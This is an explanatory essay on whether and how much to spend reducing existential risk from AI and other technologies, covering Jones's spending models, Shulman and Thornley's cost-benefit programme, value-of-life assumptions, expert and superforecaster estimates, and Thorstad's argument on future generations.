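# Is it worth paying to reduce existential risk from advanced technology if the technology will be built anyway?

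## What is existential risk, and which two decisions does it raise?

An existential risk is a chance that humanity will go extinct or lose its prospects in some equally permanent way. Some of these risks are natural, such as the impact of a large asteroid. Others come from technology, including nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and, in most of the recent literature, artificial intelligence (AI). People facing a natural risk have one decision, which is how much to spend on protection. If the risk comes from a technology still in development, they can also decide whether to build it now, later or not at all.

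Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has studied the two decisions separately. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asked when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop, given that faster economic growth might come with some chance of killing everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumed that AI will be developed and asked how much to invest in making it less dangerous.

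An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Someone who thinks AI development should go ahead could still think that far too little money goes to making it safe. Someone who wants development to stop could think that money matters even more because they expect development to continue.

### What counts as existential

In an early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002, *Existential Risks*) called a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or would permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. Permanence is a demanding requirement. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

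Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord: an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. A disaster from which people recover, even after many millennia, doesn't count. So although Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%.

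Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, because the universe will eventually run down. Greaves therefore argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe is dying out early.

### Two ways to lower a risk

Mitigation is spending or effort that lowers the chance of catastrophe from a technology without preventing its development. For AI, it includes research on how to get powerful systems to do what their developers intend and on how those systems work internally. For biotechnology, it includes detectors that can pick up unfamiliar pathogens.

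Restraint means deliberately not developing a technology, or delaying its development or deployment. One blunt method, which Shulman and Thornley mention, is for governments to pay researchers large salaries to work on something else. Some measures combine restraint and mitigation. A company that holds back a finished AI system for six months of safety tests is practising restraint, and if the tests lead to repairs, it is also mitigating the danger.

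Simple arithmetic connects the two. Let P be the chance of proceeding, meaning the probability that people develop and deploy the technology. Let p be the conditional risk, meaning the probability of existential catastrophe if they do. Then:

total risk = P × p

Suppose P is 0.95 and p is 0.10, so the total risk is 9.5%. Mitigation that halves p to 0.05 and restraint that halves P to 0.475 would each reduce the total risk to 4.75%. But restraint would also halve the chance of getting the technology's benefits, while mitigation may require only money and effort.

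Ord's 2020 estimate for AI has this form. Shulman and Thornley report that he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2120 and a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrives, then multiplied the two to get 10%. Someone who now raised the first number to 95% and kept the second would get 19%, without thinking the technology any more dangerous than Ord did.

The formula covers only the risk from the technology in question, so it leaves out dangers that would remain or grow without that technology. The two factors also may not be independent, because money spent to lower p might raise or lower P.

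### What a smaller risk is worth

To decide whether reducing a risk is worth the cost, economists start with expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, gives figures for an asteroid two kilometres across, which might kill 1.5 billion people and has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of striking in any year. That comes to 6,000 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year the actual number is zero.

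To compare expected deaths with dollars, US government agencies use the value of a statistical life. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the term with an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose a measure would lower the risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, though nobody can say who. If they would pay an average of $100 each for this reduction, together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. That total is the value of a statistical life, not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

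Economists estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they need to take a dangerous job or how much they spend on smoke detectors. Jones uses $10 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. But according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the EPA decided in January 2026 to stop putting a dollar value on lives saved when it sets rules for fine particles and ozone, saying its past estimates were too uncertain.

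The value of a statistical life comes from small risks. EPA regulations, for example, typically lower a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 at most. Parson notes that in standard theory the value per unit of risk is roughly constant only below about that level. An existential risk of 1% or 10% is well above it, so multiplying up from the $100 example assumes that the value per unit of risk stays the same for much larger risks.

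Cost-benefit analysis uses the value of a statistical life to add up what everyone would pay for a measure's benefits, then compares the sum with the measure's total cost. Cost-effectiveness is narrower and measures only how much each dollar achieves. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and prevents 500 expected deaths, or $2 million per death. It easily passes a cost-benefit test that values a life at $10 million. But if another programme could prevent deaths for $500,000 each, spending the money there would prevent four times as many.

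### Where the cost-benefit approach came from

Economists had used these tools on pollution and road safety for decades before anyone applied them at length to the end of the world. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner did so in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the book that Parson was reviewing. Posner looked closely at asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. (Superintelligent machines got a mention, but Posner set them aside as needing decades of further scientific advance.)

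Posner's main method was to work backwards from spending to probability. He divided what society spends each year to avoid a catastrophe by the loss it would cause, which gives the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. A strike by a two-kilometre asteroid would kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million per death. The spending was therefore about right only if the yearly chance of a strike was around 1 in 800 million. The estimated chance was 1 in 250,000, roughly three thousand times higher, so Posner concluded that society should spend more. Parson found this argument persuasive.

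The particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory was a harder case. Some physicists had discussed a very remote possibility that its collisions would set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. The only evident way to limit that risk was to shut down or restrict the research, so the question was whether to run the machine at all. On Posner's initial numbers, the collider was worth $400 million after costs, and the expected loss from catastrophe was $500 million, which argued against running it. But Parson showed that a different published upper bound on the probability cuts the expected loss to $10 million, which favors running it. Parson doubted that such numbers would decide the matter and thought people would more likely decide by how they weighed prudence against the pursuit of knowledge.

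So the same method gave a fairly robust answer about spending on asteroids and a very fragile one about whether to run the collider. These are only two cases, and the probabilities were much better known for asteroids than for the collider.

Parson also found a flaw in the backwards calculation. It compares total spending with the total expected loss, when the useful question is how much the next dollar would lower the risk. If no available measure can reduce a danger, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however large the danger is. And if a small sum would remove the danger entirely, there is no reason to spend more.

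Parson puts this in a short formula. Let E be spending, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and q its probability. Suppose that each 1% increase in spending lowers q by a per cent. Society wants to keep the sum of its spending and its expected loss, E + qL, as small as possible. It should therefore keep adding money until the last dollar spent cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar, and that happens when:

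E = a × q × L

Posner's rule is the special case where a equals 1. If a is 0.1, so that 1% more spending lowers the probability by 0.1%, the right amount to spend is a tenth of the expected loss. A case for spending on mitigation therefore needs estimates of both the danger and how well the spending works.

Jason Matheny extended the approach in 2007 by estimating the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction. Jones cites Posner and Matheny as forerunners who used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks.

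Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several potential catastrophes should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test by itself.

### Two meanings of "little effect"

Cost-benefit analysis weighs gains and losses across a whole society, but the people who build a technology usually don't. Economists call a gain or loss an externality when it falls on someone other than the person who makes the decision, as smoke from a factory falls on the neighbours. A company that releases a dangerous AI system keeps the profits if all goes well, but everyone on Earth bears the loss if it goes badly. Jones thinks the actions of AI companies carry "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

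A related problem is that much protection against catastrophe is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they paid, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. A country that pays for asteroid telescopes protects every other country too, so each has some reason to wait for another to pay.

Economists imagine a social planner, a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's gains and losses, to separate what would be best from what people will actually do. In Jones (2023), the working paper that preceded the 2024 article, a planner with no rivals chooses how long to let AI run. Real developers do have rivals, so they may choose differently. The claim that lowering a technology's risk would have little effect on whether it proceeds could therefore be about what the planner would choose or about what developers will do.

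Reducing existential risk may not change a careful planner's decision about whether to go ahead with a technology. Suppose the planner would go ahead only if the risk were below 5%. Mitigation then changes the decision only if it brings the risk below that threshold. If it lowers the risk from 10% to 6%, the planner would still stop. If it lowers the risk from 4% to 1%, the planner would still go ahead, though the reduction may be worth a great deal because the technology is coming and fewer people can expect to die from it.

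Or it could mean that competitors would behave the same way. Two companies might each prefer that nobody build the technology. But if each expects the other to build it regardless, stopping alone would give up the profits and barely reduce the danger. Economists and political scientists model situations like this as races. In some of these models, both companies would carry on even if p changed a lot.

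One of the two claims can easily be true when the other is false. With p at 10%, the planner in the example would stop, but the two companies might not. If mitigation lowered p to 4%, the planner would go ahead, and the companies would carry on as before. We therefore can't infer how rivals will behave from a model of a planner, or infer that a planner would approve from the fact that rivals continue despite a danger.

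## Is reducing the risk worth the cost to people now alive?

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that risk would be worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000, to each American. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones reckons that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could make sense, depending on how well the spending works. None of this includes any value for people who haven't been born yet.

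Jones compares the sum with what Covid-19 cost. People in the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and cut back their activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones gives the comparison only limited weight, because the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so it is an upper limit. A programme that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9% is worth a tenth as much. Whether people now alive should pay therefore depends on both the size of the risk and how much their money would reduce it. On plausible numbers, spending tens of billions of dollars is easily justified. Spending several per cent of GDP every year is much harder to justify, and Jones's model supports it less well than the published results suggest.

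### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to measures the US government could take. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, which is 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

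The world will have fewer than 9 billion people over the next decade, so a global catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion would kill at least five in every nine. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley conclude that Americans have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. That is roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

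The measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley project a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total. The benefit follows in three steps:

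- A reduction of 0.1 points, times 5/9, times 330 million Americans, saves about 180,000 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if every benefit came at the end of the decade, brings this down to $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Most of these inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

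The risk reduction is the least well-supported number here. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but it is a judgment, not a measurement. On the cautious version, the programme breaks even for Americans now alive at a reduction of about 0.08 percentage points, which is only slightly below the 0.1 points they claim.

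Of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for biological defences and only $10 billion is for AI. The biological spending can be justified with hardly any appeal to global catastrophe. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the yearly cost of those defences. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so that reduction would cut a yearly risk of about 1% by a fifth.

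The AI part has no such record, but it is very cheap. By the same cautious calculation, the benefits to Americans alive today would cover a cost of $10 billion if the spending lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000.

### How much is the right amount?

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still be far too small, or larger than it should be. Jones therefore looks for the best level of spending on AI risk. In the model, a representative person has income y, spends x of it on mitigation and consumes the rest, c. The chance that AI kills everyone is p(x), which falls as x rises. If u(c) is the satisfaction that the person gets from consumption, V is the value of the rest of their life and β discounts the future, they choose x to make this as large as possible:

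u(c) + [1 − p(x)] × βV

At the best x, shifting one more dollar in either direction can't help. Economists call this the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −p′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction the person gives up by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving.

This can be rearranged into something close to Parson's rule that spending should equal a × q × L. Jones tries deliberately low numbers: a risk that falls by 0.01% when spending rises by 1% (a = 0.01), a risk of 1% (q), and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption (L). Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8%, which Jones reads as 1.8% of GDP.

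A fuller answer needs a curve for how the risk responds to money. Jones assumes that money can remove a share m of the risk and can't touch the rest. Spending one year's GDP would remove a fraction f of the removable part, and each further year's GDP would remove the same fraction of whatever is left. If society spends a share s of GDP every year for T years before the danger arrives, and p₀ is the risk with no mitigation at all, then:

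p = p₀ × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − f)^(sT)]

In the baseline, p₀ is 1%, m and f are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and unlimited spending would lower it only to 0.5%.

The value of life starts at $10 million, or about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Jones cuts the multiple to about 120, mainly because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left by the time the danger arrives. Removing the avoidable half of a 1% risk is then worth 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. (The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing.)

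Jones first offers an approximate solution, which subtracts 1/(f × T) from that value:

s ≈ 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

This would mean spending 40% of GDP every year for a decade. Jones says the approximation isn't valid at such a high level, and it fails for two reasons. First, it understates how quickly the returns to spending fall. At 40% a year, the decade's spending would total four years' GDP. Each year's GDP spent this way halves the avoidable risk, so by the end another dollar would achieve one-sixteenth of what the first one did, while the approximation puts this at a third. Correcting this alone lowers the answer to about 21%. Second, the approximation leaves out how people value each remaining dollar more as they become poorer. In Jones's model, someone who gives up 40% of their consumption values the next dollar 2.8 times as much as before. With both corrections, the answer is 15.8% of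 GDP a year, which would leave a risk of 0.67%.

The best share to spend varies considerably with the inputs. It rises to 23.2% if the initial risk is 2%, and falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% or the value of life is halved. It is 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. More effective ways of reducing risk don't always justify more spending. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk, the best share is 12.5%, below the baseline, because society removes most of that risk sooner.

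To allow for uncertainty about all of these at once, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%, and the removable share from none to all of it. The best share of GDP to spend each year averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These figures come from the March 2025 draft, and Jones repeated them in slides that August. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), gives no averages, but it keeps the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

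The zeros come from a simple condition. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar isn't worth its cost, which in the model happens roughly when:

f × T × (value of removing the avoidable risk, in years of GDP) < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the value falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the product is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. With the other inputs at their baseline, the exact solution gives a threshold of about 0.24% initial risk, above which some spending is worthwhile.

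### A mismatch in the units

These answers can't be right as they stand. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year would cost each American about $134,000 over the decade and remove only a third of a 1% risk. Removing the whole risk would be worth just $100,000.

The trouble is the length of the period. Jones's model measures spending and income over the whole ten years, but it measures the value of life in years of consumption. A life worth 120 years' consumption is worth only 12 ten-year periods' consumption, so the model makes survival look ten times too valuable next to the money spent on it. Once the units match, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing:

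f × (value of removing the avoidable risk, in years of GDP) < 1

The baseline now gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero. The same conclusion follows without the model, because spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person.

With the other inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the survey median that Jones cites, the corrected model gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. Most of the 10 million simulations would give zero, because they include no risk above 2%. The quick estimate also shrinks, because it is 1.8% of a single year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18% a year, which for the United States is still more than $50 billion a year.

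This doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste. It shows how much depends on the assumption that a year's GDP, about $30 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. Dividing cost by the value of life gives the fall in risk that a programme has to achieve, whatever the shape of the curve:

| Spending over ten years | Cost per American | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
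| $10 billion in total | $29 | 0.0003 points |
| $100 billion a year | $2,900 | 0.03 points |
| 1% of GDP a year | $8,500 | 0.085 points |
| 15.8% of GDP a year | $134,000 | 1.34 points |

At a 1% risk, $100 billion a year is worth paying if it removes about 3% of that risk, and 1% of GDP a year is worth paying if it removes about 8%. In the slides, Jones calls $100 billion "straightforward to justify". That seems reasonable if the money is at all well spent, but it doesn't follow from the baseline, in which $100 billion a year would lower the risk by only about 0.01 percentage points.

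### How much safety does money buy?

The case for large spending is weakest on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones uses illustrative values for the share of the risk that can be removed and for the effectiveness of spending. He varies both widely but estimates neither from data. Shulman and Thornley also rely on judgment, and theirs is far more optimistic. Their $400 billion is a little over 1% of a year's GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, that amount would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, while they assume 0.1, more than twenty times as much. The comparison is rough because the two papers cover different dangers. Despite their very different assumptions about what the money would do, both papers conclude that society should spend much more.

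There is some reason to expect the first few billion dollars to reduce risk more than Jones's curve implies. If funders pick the most promising projects first, early money achieves more than later money. On Jones's curve, the first dollar is only about 40% more effective than the average dollar in the first $30 trillion. It would be surprising if the difference were that small for safety research.

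But it isn't obvious what governments would be buying. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, while the nature of an investment against AI catastrophe is less clear. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly more, but notes that the technology for deflecting asteroids is better, and better defined, than anything available for AI. Lashkari adds that most of the mitigation measures in a well-known list by Bengio and colleagues would also affect how AI develops. If so, they would slow progress, and that loss doesn't appear in a safety budget.

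Some very large figures are based on the assumption that mitigation works perfectly. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that a social planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even using the computer scientist Yann LeCun's low estimates of that risk. But they compare a risky AI with one that is certain to turn out well. Their 10% is the value of complete safety, so, like the $100,000, it is a ceiling on what to pay for a real programme.

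### How likely is the catastrophe?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

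That 5% doesn't fit the calculation exactly, because the question had no deadline, while Jones's baseline covers the next ten years. The question also included disempowerment, which might leave billions of people alive, but the calculation's value of life applies only to deaths. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect such answers, including overconfidence and question framing. He also quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective.

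The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures. Between May and June 2026, it asked AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, they put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, they put it at 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates.

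A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity needn't be existential, but it matters a great deal to people now alive. A 5% chance of one gives the average person at least a 0.5% chance of dying. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth at least $50,000 for the average person.

Some current and former employees of AI companies give much higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a date. These individual statements are a poor guide to what researchers think on average, partly because people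 who expect disaster may be more likely to speak up.

At the other extreme are the superforecasters in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments and had participants debate their forecasts in teams. They defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The medians, which the institute published with Hadshar in 2023, were:

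| Chance that AI causes extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT, so they are now mostly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looked at 38 questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, so the record so far doesn't show which group to trust. Accuracy about events within three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy about extinction by 2100.

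More discussion might not close the gap. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Someone who accepts the low forecasts should reject spending several per cent of GDP, but a smaller amount may still be worthwhile. The superforecasters put the risk at 0.03% by 2050. Removing that risk would be worth $3,000 to each American, or about $1 trillion for the country, so a $10 billion programme would be worth its cost if it eliminated 1% of the danger. Their forecast for 2030 is only 0.0001%. Removing that risk would be worth $10 a head, or $3.4 billion nationally, so a $10 billion programme that helped only until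 2030 would cost more than it was worth.

The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned in a similar way. When the organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the margin, even though the superforecasters considered the absolute risk small.

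### Does the value of one life scale up to everyone's?

All these calculations apply a value inferred from small, separate risks to a danger that would kill everyone at once. There are two reasons to doubt that step.

The amount people would pay to reduce a risk of death may not rise in proportion to the risk. Hardly anyone could pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance of death, whatever they would pay to avoid a tiny one. Jones's model partly accounts for this, since giving up consumption becomes more painful as spending rises. Very small risks raise the opposite problem, because people may pay almost nothing to avoid them. For this reason, Posner used a value of only $50,000 per life when writing about particle accelerators. A law article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), rejects this adjustment on the ground that a life is worth the same however small the chance of losing it. If people ignore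 tiny risks out of confusion, a cost-benefit analysis based on their behaviour will reproduce that confusion. In any case, Posner's figure was for risks far smaller than 1%.

The other reason is that the deaths would all come at once. Chevalier observes that Jones has to treat the loss of all human life as the sum of the individual losses, but societies may not see it that way. US spending on asteroid defence, for instance, implies a much lower value per life. That could mean that people really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Alternatively, Chevalier suggests, the public may find low probabilities hard to judge.

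For a person who cares only about staying alive, a 1% chance of death is about as bad whether or not everybody else dies too. Someone who also cares about their children and friends has more to lose when all of them face the danger together. US and British officials have recommended putting a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to deaths from a nuclear winter or an engineered plague, which is another reason to put a higher value on preventing them.

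The value placed on a life would have to be much lower to overturn the case for a programme like Shulman and Thornley's. If the programme reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth its cost to Americans now alive as long as a life is worth at least about $5.4 million. If it reduces risk by 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the threshold is about $1.1 million.

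## How much more is it worth if future generations count?

If only people now alive count, a nuclear war that kills everyone is slightly worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it also kills the remaining 1%. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was very much worse, because it would also prevent every life that might have followed. Survivors of a war that killed 99% could rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

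Bostrom estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for the next billion years, there would be at least 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives of ordinary length. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.000001 percentage points would then save 100 million lives in expectation, even if nobody ever settled space. Almost none of those people exist yet, so the figure matters only to someone who thinks it is good for more happy people to live.

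### A small cut in risk against a long delay

Ten years earlier, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) began with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and Bostrom supposed that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

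But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can hasten or delay progress by decades at most. Losing 10 million years of a billion-year future takes away 1% of it, as does lowering the chance of having that future by one percentage point. Bostrom therefore held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If he is right, the time lost to restraint hardly matters as long as restraint makes a technology even slightly safer.

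Delay matters much more on a person-affecting view, which here counts only people who already exist. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would shorten each of their lives by about 40 years. But advanced technology might let some of them live far longer if it came soon enough. They would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

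### The cost of saving a year of life

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by preventing extinction from disease. They considered spending about $250 billion over a century to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. They assumed this would cut the risk of extinction by only 1% of its current level, because anyone designing a pathogen to kill everyone would try to defeat medical defences.

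For the risk itself, one of their sources was an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. They also assumed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, which they rounded to 10¹⁶ years of life. So:

cost per year of life = $250 billion ÷ (2% × 1% × 10¹⁶) = $0.125

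With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest risk estimate, which is based on the danger from research on modified flu viruses, the cost rises to $1,600. That is still very cheap, since health systems in rich countries typically consider anything below $100,000 reasonable.

They then discounted future costs and benefits by 5% a year, which gives distant generations almost no weight. The cost was $1,300 with the 2% risk, but at least $330,000 with the estimates from flu research. So the programme is worth buying for its near-term benefits alone if the risk is 2%, but if the risk is tiny, the case for it depends on counting people who will live long after us.

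The 12.5-cent figure relies on two assumptions that are hard to reconcile. If engineered pandemics kept posing a 2% risk of extinction every century, humanity would last about 5,000 years on average, not 1.6 million.

### If every century is as dangerous as this one

The philosopher David Thorstad made this problem general in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it gains v for this century, v for the next with probability 1 − r, and so on:

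v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, so the gain is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future is also shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

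Pessimism about risk makes each percentage point of reduction less valuable. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v.

Thorstad also tested versions of the model that favor reducing risk. If the value of a century grows in proportion to how far away it is, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If it grows with the square of that distance, the cut is worth 4.5v. In the original model, even a 10% cut that lasted through every future century would be worth only five-ninths of v.

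The result changes dramatically if later centuries are safer. Let s be the risk in every century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth v/s, and the gain becomes:

f × r × v/s = f × v × r/s

When r is 20% and s is 0.1%, r/s is 200, so a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 20 centuries instead of a tenth of a century.

The idea that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives is known as the time of perils hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase. For someone who thinks the present danger is high, the astronomical case for mitigation rests on it. The safe period also has to come soon, as these values for a 10% cut in a 20% risk show. The first row follows from the formula above, and the rest are Thorstad's:

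| How long the 20% risk lasts | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

The same assumptions determine how much future generations add to the loss from extinction. If 8 billion living people would each lose 40 years, their loss is 320 billion years of life. The next table compares the whole future with that figure, using a population of 10 billion except in the last row:

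| Assumption about the future | Average length if humanity survives this century | Loss compared with living people's alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at 20% per century | 500 years | 16 times |
| Risk falls to 0.1% per century | 100,000 years | 3,000 times |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption | 1.6 million years | 50,000 times |
| Bostrom's billion people on Earth | 1 billion years | 3 million times |

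Even in the top row, mitigation is a good deal more valuable. With a future of 500 years, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme would cost about $250 per year of life at a 2% risk, 2,000 times their original figure but still far below $100,000. Thorstad accepts that some mitigation may be worth its cost for people alive today, but disputes the claim that it is astronomically more important than, say, fighting poverty.

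Bostrom's trade between risk and delay also shrinks. Removing one percentage point of risk now is worth only five years of human existence if the risk stays at 20% per century, and 1,000 years if it later falls to 0.1%, both far less than Bostrom's 10 million years.

### Will the danger pass?

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad argues that they should therefore expect the risk to grow, since future technology will probably be even more powerful.

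Bostrom gives reasons to expect the opposite in the long run. Once people have discovered most of what there is to discover, few dangerous inventions will be left to find. By then they may also have self-sustaining colonies in space and superintelligent advisers. Commenting on an outline of Thorstad's paper (Harris 2023, *Summary*), Wei Dai added that a permanent risk of 10% per century would require some threat with no affordable defence, and put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

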